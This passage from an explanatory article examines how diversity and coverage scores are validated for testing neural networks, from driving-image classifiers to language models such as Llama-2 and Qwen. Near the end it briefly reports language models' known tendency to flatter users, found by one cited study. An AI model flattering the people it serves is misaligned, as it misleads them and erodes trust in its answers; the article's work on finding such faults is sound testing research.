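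The same problem can arise with other inputs. When two inputs produce the same activations in a layer through which all the information passes, everything after that layer is the same too, including the output. If the correct answers differ, the network must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs. An activation score for that layer would count them as duplicates, even though testing both is certain to reveal an error. In a real network, the pedestrian would usually change the activations a little, but a small change adds little to the score and may not change the output.

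When two frames produce equal activations, the tester can skip one if the difference between them doesn't matter, as with two shapes of cloud. But she can't determine from this layer's activations whether she is skipping a cloud or a pedestrian, whatever formula she applies. An earlier layer may still respond to the pedestrian, since the pixels differ, but early layers also respond to many details that are irrelevant to driving. She needs information from outside the network, such as a person's description of the frame or the features of another network that represents pedestrians.

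### Diversity, coverage and errors

Part of the dispute arises because Yuan and colleagues expect test sets that are more diverse, or that reveal more faults, to have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues answer that diversity, fault detection and coverage are separate properties. A small example shows how a test set can have more of one without having more of the others.

Suppose a tester cares only about how far a driver can see. She divides visibility from 0 to 10 kilometres into ten equal bands and counts the bands she has tested. She measures a set's diversity as the average difference in visibility between pairs of its frames. The network fails whenever visibility is below one kilometre, always for the same reason.

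| Visibility in the four frames (km) | Average difference | Bands covered | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1.7 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 of 10 | 4 |

The set of extremes is the most diverse, the set of middling values has the highest coverage, and the set of foggy frames produces the most errors. A study that uses one of these properties to check a score for another can reject a good score or accept a bad one. The three properties may well rise together over many ordinary sets, but researchers have to show that by experiment and can't assume it when choosing what to check a score against.

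Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers should drop diversity as a goal and prioritize inputs the network is likely to misclassify, since the purpose of testing is to find such errors. The six scores they derive for prioritizing inputs revealed more errors than diversity scores in all their comparisons. Diversity scores were particularly weak at identifying errors caused by small changes to an input.

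This is good advice for a tester who wants as many errors as possible. By that standard, the four foggy frames are the best set in the table, although all four errors have the same cause. A tester who labels the set of extremes finds the same fault and also learns that the network works in clear weather. Diversity is still useful to a tester who wants to find different faults or learn where the network succeeds.

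### Defining diversity before claiming it

Dataset builders have the same difficulty. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Even "diverse weather" meant nine weather categories in one dataset and only three in another. Some creators also assumed that a large dataset is a diverse one, an assumption Yuan and colleagues criticise in the older coverage criteria.

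Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring diversity the way social scientists measure intelligence or wellbeing, which nobody can observe directly. The researcher defines the concept, chooses something observable to stand for it, and then checks the measurement. Two of the checks they describe apply directly to diversity scores: convergent validity, which means that different measurements of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measurement does not change with unrelated things. If a team defines diversity as variety of weather, its score should agree with a count of weather types and should not rise because of camera noise.

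The two teams largely measured different things. If Yuan and colleagues define diversity as variety of content, the real and noisy sets are a fair test of whether a criterion responds more to content than to noise, but they were wrong to treat that definition as obvious. The activation histograms are also a fair standard for someone who defines diversity by the network's internal behaviour, though they are a poor choice among such standards.

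Almost half of the datasets in the review (48.5%) were evaluated by how well a model performed after training. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may assess the wrong thing, since a model can improve by learning a shortcut that works only on that data. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) give an example of misleading performance in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, where they trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Networks trained only on male patients did slightly better than those trained on everyone, with an average score of 0.813 against 0.796 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, even though X-rays of men alone are not more diverse. Nearly two thirds of the positive cases were men, so the male set had a higher share of the examples the networks needed.

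### One formula with three kinds of features

Sourget and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, the effective number of different items, for the same X-rays with three kinds of features: raw pixels, a description of edge directions in the image, and the features of Inception, a network trained on photographs. The X-rays came from two scanners, one made by Philips and one by ImagingDynamics.

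| Set of X-rays | Pixels | Edges | Inception features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.96 | 28.49 | 5.24 |
| Women only | 3.09 | 27.46 | 5.19 |
| Men only | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 |
| Philips scanner only | 2.87 | 23.50 | 6.07 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner only | 2.56 | 23.29 | 3.96 |

Each kind of features ranks a different set as the most diverse. A radiology resident interviewed for the study named the scanner as the main source of diversity, because manufacturers process the raw image differently, which changes its texture. With Inception features, however, removing every X-ray from one of the two scanners raised the Vendi score from 5.24 to 6.07. Part of the reason may be that the score falls when a set contains many similar items, and the ImagingDynamics X-rays seem to have similar Inception features. One resident's opinion is weak evidence, and the resident was not asked to rank these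 five sets. But a hospital that relied on the Inception score would discard half its data, and with it the variation that the resident considers most important.

The choice of features can also reverse which of two sets scores as more diverse. For handwritten digits, the Vendi score computed from pixels was 38.2 for thin strokes and 13.9 for thick ones, but the score computed from edges was 9.7 for thin strokes and 10.2 for thick ones.

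### What people call diverse

Human judgement seems the natural standard for semantic diversity, but people need to know which differences count. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of image sets built around one attribute and asked which set was more diverse. If the attribute is colour, for example, apples in several colours should count as more diverse than different objects that are all red.

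When asked which of two image sets was more diverse, without being told which attribute to compare, people gave the expected answer for only 30.0% of pairs with four images per set and 26.7% with eight. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, asking people to count the different values of the attribute first raised the figure further, to 77.9%. People can be good at judging diversity and still score low when the attribute isn't named, because they may be comparing a different one. For example, someone might reasonably find a red apple, a red car and a red chair more varied than three apples of different colors, when the researchers had color in mind.

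The expected answers weren't always right. One set the researchers had labelled diverse showed chairs in different materials, including metal, iron and aluminium, but every participant counted only three or four kinds because the chairs looked alike.

Albuquerque and colleagues then collected ratings of pictures from five image generators, naming the attribute and asking participants to count its values in each set. Participants agreed closely with one another. The Vendi score matched their choice of the more diverse set in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the choice of features made little difference. Agreement rose to about 80% when people had counted at least five more values in one set than in the other. The Vendi score is therefore fairly reliable for detecting large differences in a named attribute, but unreliable for small ones. Each set contained eight generated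 pictures of everyday things such as apples and chairs, and agreement on 100 driving frames could be higher or lower.

Larger sets are also hard for people to judge. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that workers struggled with sets of more than ten short texts, and that they gave low diversity ratings to varied but low-quality texts unless told to ignore quality. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), three people compared collections of generated text. When the texts in a collection began the same way, people tended to ignore the repeated openings and judge the rest. The automatic score included the openings and agreed less with people's judgments in these cases.

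Human ratings of diversity in wording and in meaning can also correlate best with different scores. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) tested scores based on whether a model classifies two replies as contradicting each other or one as following from the other. The score that correlated best with human ratings of diversity in meaning, at 0.64, reached only 0.41 for wording. A different version was best for wording, at 0.69. A score that has been checked against "human judgement" may therefore have passed for one kind of diversity but not the other.

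### Checking a score for a stated use

Suppose the tester wants her 100 frames to vary in weather, road type and traffic. Someone has to list the values of each, such as dry, rain, snow and fog for weather. Several people should then label a collection of frames independently, because categories they often disagree on are too vague to use. With the labels, she can assess diversity by counting instead of judging 100 frames at a glance.

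A researcher can use the labelled frames to build pairs of sets that are the same size and differ in only one respect. One set might contain four kinds of weather and the other two, with the same roads and traffic in both. A useful score should be higher for the more varied set in nearly every pair. Other pairs should have the same content but differ in camera noise or overall brightness, and the score should hardly change between them. The test also needs pairs in which one set includes pedestrians that the tested network fails to represent. An activation score will probably do badly on these pairs, and the researcher should know that before relying on it.

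A team interested in behavioural diversity needs a different check, because labels describe the scene and not how the network reaches its answer. The team could cover the lane markings in some frames and the tail lights in others, and see which change affects the steering. A set where the steering depends on lane markings in some frames and tail lights in others should score higher than an equally large set where it depends only on lane markings, even if all the frames look much the same to a person.

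Kim and colleagues suggest checking a coverage criterion on a series of test sets, each containing the one before it. Each set tests at least as much as the previous one, so a researcher can measure how strongly the criterion responds as the sets grow. This avoids having to assume a ranking of unrelated sets, but it works only for criteria that never fall as inputs are added. It also can't show which of two equally large sets is more diverse.

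## Whether the findings hold for language models

Most of the evidence on diversity scores comes from small networks that classify images. Guo and colleagues list generalisation to other tasks and models as an open challenge for coverage-guided testing. Language models are an important case, and nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate set of activations for each token. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token by itself.

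Suppose the tester is now checking a bank's chat assistant and can pay people to read 100 of its answers. She wants 100 customer messages, or prompts, that differ in ways that matter. Counting shared words won't reliably find them, because "I've lost my card" and "My Visa has gone missing" ask for the same help in mostly different words, while "Cancel my card" and "Don't cancel my card" differ by one word and ask for opposite things. The assistant's answers are also harder to compare than an image classifier's labels. The classifier picks one of ten classes, but the assistant can word a correct answer in thousands of ways, so someone has to judge which answers are wrong.

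### What counts as a covered unit

For a text of 20 tokens, each neuron has 20 activations, and neuron coverage (NC) needs a rule for combining them. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages them. Averaging saves computing time and gives one stable value per text, but it can hide a strong response to a single word. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 at the word "don't" and 0 at the other 19 tokens. Its average is 0.5, so NC doesn't count it at a threshold of 0.75, even though that word reverses the customer's request.

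*LeCov* (2024) defines coverage over the steps in which a language model generates its answer, one token per step. Its "instant" criteria apply to single steps, while its "frequent" criterion counts a neuron only if it is active more than r times. If the 20 tokens were a generated answer, the neuron above would meet an instant criterion but not the frequent one.

A tester must also decide which numbers inside a transformer count as neurons. Ren and colleagues include the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, as well as the feed-forward step's intermediate values. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which attention uses to work out how tokens influence one another. They suggest that future criteria include these numbers, which may carry more information about errors.

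Some criteria are impractical for large models. NLC needs a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, so a layer with 4,096 outputs requires a table of 16.8 million entries, compared with 7,056 for the 84 neurons in LeNet-5's last hidden layer. Ren and colleagues dropped top-k coverage because it was too computationally demanding. They also dropped Importance-Driven Coverage and neuron path coverage, partly because they consider relevance propagation limited to classification models, so their study provides no evidence about criteria that select neurons by relevance.

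### Errors and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues give detailed results for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They trained the models further on four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also used two generation tasks, translation and summarisation.

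They tested NBC, SNAC, NC with three thresholds, KMNC with three section counts, NLC with and without its update rule, and the causal criterion of Ji and colleagues, which measures how many connections between neurons the test set's activations reveal. Across three model types, these eleven settings make 33 combinations.

One experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors, using 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and two altered versions of them. In the noise version, small changes such as "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer the same. In the adversarial version, changes such as "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong. The experiment compared coverage after adding each version separately to the original texts. Because both versions have 5,000 texts, the comparison avoids the set-size problem that weakened DeepGauge's results.

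In the published table, noise raised the scores by an average of 4.6 percentage points and adversarial texts by 4.8. Ren and colleagues give the difference as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in one passage, while the difference calculated from the table's rounded values is 0.23 percentage points. On any of these figures, nearly all of the increase comes from adding altered texts and hardly any from the errors. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so coverage probably responds slightly to errors. The largest gap was for NC at a threshold of 0.75 on models of Llama-2's type, where the score rose by 1.9 points with noise and 4.1 with adversarial texts.

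Some criteria had little room to increase. BERT reached 100% NC at a threshold of 0.25 on the original texts alone. NBC, which is meant to count unusual activations, was between 45% and 50% for BERT on ordinary texts, compared with 4.1% for ResNet-50 on ordinary images. The ranges that define "usual" may have been too narrow, perhaps because they came from a small sample.

The experiment covers only errors caused by changing letters or words in texts the model had originally got right. It therefore cannot show whether coverage reflects errors on unaltered text, such as an assistant quoting the wrong fee in reply to a normally worded question. The experiment also did not group the errors into faults.

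### Two tests of diversity

Ren and colleagues use "distribution diversity" to mean how widely a test set spreads over the possible inputs. They adapted the experiment that Yuan and colleagues used for NLC and built three sets: 5,000 real texts, 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small sample of those texts, and a larger set of such copies. Their paper gives the sample size as 100 texts in one passage and as 10% of the 5,000 in another. They ranked the real texts as most diverse and the smaller set of copies as least diverse, and called this ranking the ground truth. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2 on the classification tasks.

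| Criterion | 5,000 real texts | Larger set of copies | 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 87.5% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| NBC | 45.0% | 36.2% | 26.3% |
| NLC, without update rule | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Causal criterion | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

They report that the scores followed the assumed ranking in 26 of 33 combinations, but one of those 26 did not follow it. NLC with its update rule gave T5's real texts 0.479, lower than the 0.481 it gave the larger set of copies. On the two generation tasks, 18 of 22 combinations followed the ranking. Most of the failures came from NLC, whose update rule makes it depend on the order of the texts, and from NC at low thresholds.

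Part of this ranking reflects size, because most of the scores never fall when texts are added, so the larger set of copies has an advantage over the smaller one. When only the two sets of 5,000 are compared, which removes that advantage, the real texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 combinations and tied in the other three, where NC was at least 99% for both sets. The older criteria did much better on these texts than on images, possibly because Yuan and colleagues measured only what each set added beyond the training data.

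The researchers assumed the ranking that they checked the scores against. Their test avoids the circularity of DeepGD's because they built the sets without using the scores, and few people would call thousands of versions of 100 texts more varied than 5,000 different texts. But such an extreme contrast is easy to detect. Ren and colleagues also kept the number of texts fixed and gradually increased the number of originals behind the copies, and coverage generally rose. That is better evidence because the size of the set can't explain the increase. Still, neither experiment tests the choice the bank's tester has to make, which is between sets of 100 real messages that contain no copies.

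"Category diversity" is how evenly a set covers the classes. The least diverse set had 2,500 texts from one class, the next had 5,000 from the same class, and the most diverse had 5,000 split equally between two classes. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 combinations. This is unsurprising, because activations depend strongly on class in image networks too, and each model had learned to separate these classes. A tester can get the same information by counting the classes the model predicts.

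### Coverage as a guide to generating texts

In the last experiment, a program altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words, to make 10,000 new ones. With random changes alone, 15.89% of the new texts were adversarial. When the program also kept non-adversarial texts that raised coverage and altered them again, the share was 16.04% with NC, 18.15% with NBC, 18.01% with SNAC and 20.45% with all three together.

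The 4.56% in the abstract is the percentage-point difference between random changes and all three criteria combined, which amounts to 29% more adversarial texts. Each criterion alone added between 0.15 and 2.26 points, and the 0.15 for NC could easily be chance. The introduction gives the increase as 3.35%, which matches none of the published results.

Even the larger gains may not come from coverage. The guided program altered some texts repeatedly, while the random program, as Ren and colleagues describe it, altered only the original texts. Repeated changes move a text further from the original and may cause more errors for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would let the random program also make further changes to altered texts that had not caused errors.

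On the generation tasks, the measure of success was the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely generated text matches the wording of a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random changes and 10.65% with all three criteria. But replacing a word in the input with a synonym can change the wording of a summary without making it wrong, so a lower BLEU doesn't always mean an error.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria can assess simple diversity but are "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors. Their evidence supports the conclusion about adversarial errors for the criteria they tested. Their evidence on diversity covers only simple cases, because the criteria detected near-copies and missing classes but were not tested on subtler differences. The results were similar for models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, though all the models date from 2023 or earlier and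 the largest language models are far bigger.

### Measuring prompts from outside the model

The companies behind closed models usually don't let outside testers read activations, so Ren and colleagues could study only open models. Testers of a closed assistant must rely on the prompts and answers. Much of the recent research on this concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models.

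*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) separates three kinds of diversity in benchmark questions. Lexical diversity is the variety of words, measured by the entropy of word frequencies. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the questions' text embeddings. Knowledge diversity is how much the pattern of right and wrong answers differs between questions, on the assumption that questions testing the same ability produce similar patterns.

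Two questions can tell different stories but require the same reasoning. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen language models, gives an example from two maths benchmarks. One question is about the percentage of Candy's spools of thread that are blue, and the other is about the percentage of Gina's socks that are red. Both need the same calculation, so a model that can answer one can probably answer the other. An embedding that mostly reflects the story would miss this similarity. *General365* (2026) therefore uses an embedding map to examine the spread of its questions and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge how similar the reasoning is in each pair. The second measure is closer to what a tester wants, but it depends on how well Gemini recognises similar reasoning.

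Checks of embedding measures can also rely on assumed rankings of which datasets are more diverse. *JE-IRT* (2025) found that the embeddings of questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, spread more widely around their average direction than those from other benchmarks, and described this as expected. Like counting image classes, this shows that the measure detects an obvious difference in topics.

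*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses both the questions' text and models' answers to remove redundant questions. It measures text redundancy by the dot product of two questions' embeddings, and ranking redundancy by the correlation between two questions' results across many models, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The method discards a question if it is too similar to an earlier one by either measure, then searches for a small subset that predicts each model's score on the full benchmark. With 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the typical prediction error was 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 for random subsets. With 500 questions, the errors were 0.4 and 1.0 points. The search probably contributes much of this gain, so the figures don't isolate the value of removing similar questions.

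Predicting scores is also a different goal from finding faults. A question that every model answers in the same dangerous way does not help rank the models, but it is the one a tester most needs. The same caution applies to whole benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks carried only about 1.7 independent signals. Two benchmarks that test different things can still rank models almost identically, because better models do better at everything. Conversely, *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), which examines tests for models that handle images as well as text, notes that noisy results can make a benchmark look distinctive.

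Testers can also sort questions by topic or skill. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of MATH, a collection of competition problems, where accuracy was 54% overall but ranged from 27% to 74% by topic. With such a taxonomy, testers can measure semantic diversity directly and see which topics are missing. However, Bohacek and colleagues point out that topic labels are often too coarse and take a lot of human work to produce. For the bank, "lost cards" might be one topic, even though a customer who lost a card abroad and one who suspects theft need different answers.

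*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) is the work closest to the tester's problem, because it uses diversity to search for failures. The researchers test prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. They choose new inputs by how much their text differs from earlier inputs, taking into account which of those passed or failed. They report finding failures with fewer tests and getting more varied outputs. Their distances compare strings of characters, so they measure only raw-input diversity, but the researchers validated the method against failures, which most benchmark studies don't do.

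*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) measures distance only from failures already found:

distance(x) = the smallest embedding distance between x and any earlier failing input

If the assistant has already failed on a message about a lost card, another message about a lost card scores low and one about a mortgage scores high. The aim is to find different faults instead of the same one repeatedly. But the assistant may fail on both the lost-card and mortgage messages because it mishandles dates, in which case they reveal only one fault.

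### Interpretable features as coverage units

A tester who can read a model's activations could count the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are more meaningful than neurons. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features in a large dictionary. A feature often responds to something a person can name, such as Chinese text. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* hold roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

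*Qwen-Scope* counts a feature as covered if it is active at the last token of at least one question, which is neuron coverage with features in place of neurons. To measure redundancy, it adds a benchmark's questions in random order and tracks what share of the benchmark's features they have reached:

feature redundancy = average share reached × number of questions / number of features

If two benchmarks have 1,000 questions each, and every question within a benchmark adds the same number of new features, the average share is 0.5 for both. The redundancy is then 0.5 for a benchmark that activates 1,000 features in total and 0.25 for one that activates 2,000.

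The Qwen team compared this score with how few questions are needed to reproduce the ranking of 26 partly trained models. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation was about 0.85. Benchmark size may explain part of this correlation, because feature redundancy tends to rise with the number of questions (the dictionary is limited), and a larger benchmark needs a smaller share of its questions for a stable ranking. But size can't explain all of it, since GSM8K has fewer than half as many questions as MMLU-Redux yet is more redundant. Controlling for size would show how much of the correlation remains.

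The features also show overlap between benchmarks. MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely omit GSM8K. That may be true for ranking models, but a tester looking for faults would want to know what the remaining 37% of GSM8K's features are.

Bohacek and colleagues look for such gaps. They average each feature's activation over all tokens of a question, then compare the feature's total for the benchmark with the average for all features. Across ten benchmarks, 314 of Llama 3.1 8B's features were missing entirely, about 1% of the dictionary. One was labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which would matter for a bank's assistant. Not every gap matters, since another language model classified only 4.9% to 34.5% of the features as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The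 labels, which were generated automatically, also need checking. One of the ten most covered features was labelled as being about English Premier League football, which is odd for a suite that mostly tests maths, reasoning and bias.

As validation, Bohacek and colleagues report that their method recovered known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to flatter the user, and that the scores changed little when they left out a random 20% of the questions. The second result is evidence that the scores are stable, but neither result shows that filling the gaps exposes new errors. They suggest writing questions for poorly covered features as future work, which would make it possible to test whether it does.

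They prefer internal features to text embeddings because embeddings come from another network and their dimensions are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent. The same problem arises with the driving network that never learned to detect pedestrians. But they repeated the analysis of Llama with features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes. If that holds more widely, a tester could run her prompts through an open model and count the features they activate, even if the assistant she is testing is closed. She would then be measuring diversity with an outside network, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with VGG-16.

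The two dictionaries agreed on themes but not on individual features. Llama's dictionary is 2.8 times as large as Gemma's. It has a feature for explaining how long things take, while the closest match in Gemma's is a broader feature for dates and number sequences. A finer dictionary gives more targets to cover, so the same prompts can get a different score. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) states the general problem in its title. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses feature coverage to guide the generation of new training data. It argues that SAE features measure coverage exactly, while clusters of embeddings only approximate it. But it defines coverage by those features, so this doesn't show that they are the right units.

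*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that an SAE recovers concepts less reliably if they were absent or extremely rare in its training data. Suppose a customer sends a bank's assistant a message dictated by a fraudster on the phone. If hardly any of the training texts resembled that message, the SAE may have no feature for it, and adding it to the 100 prompts might not raise the score.
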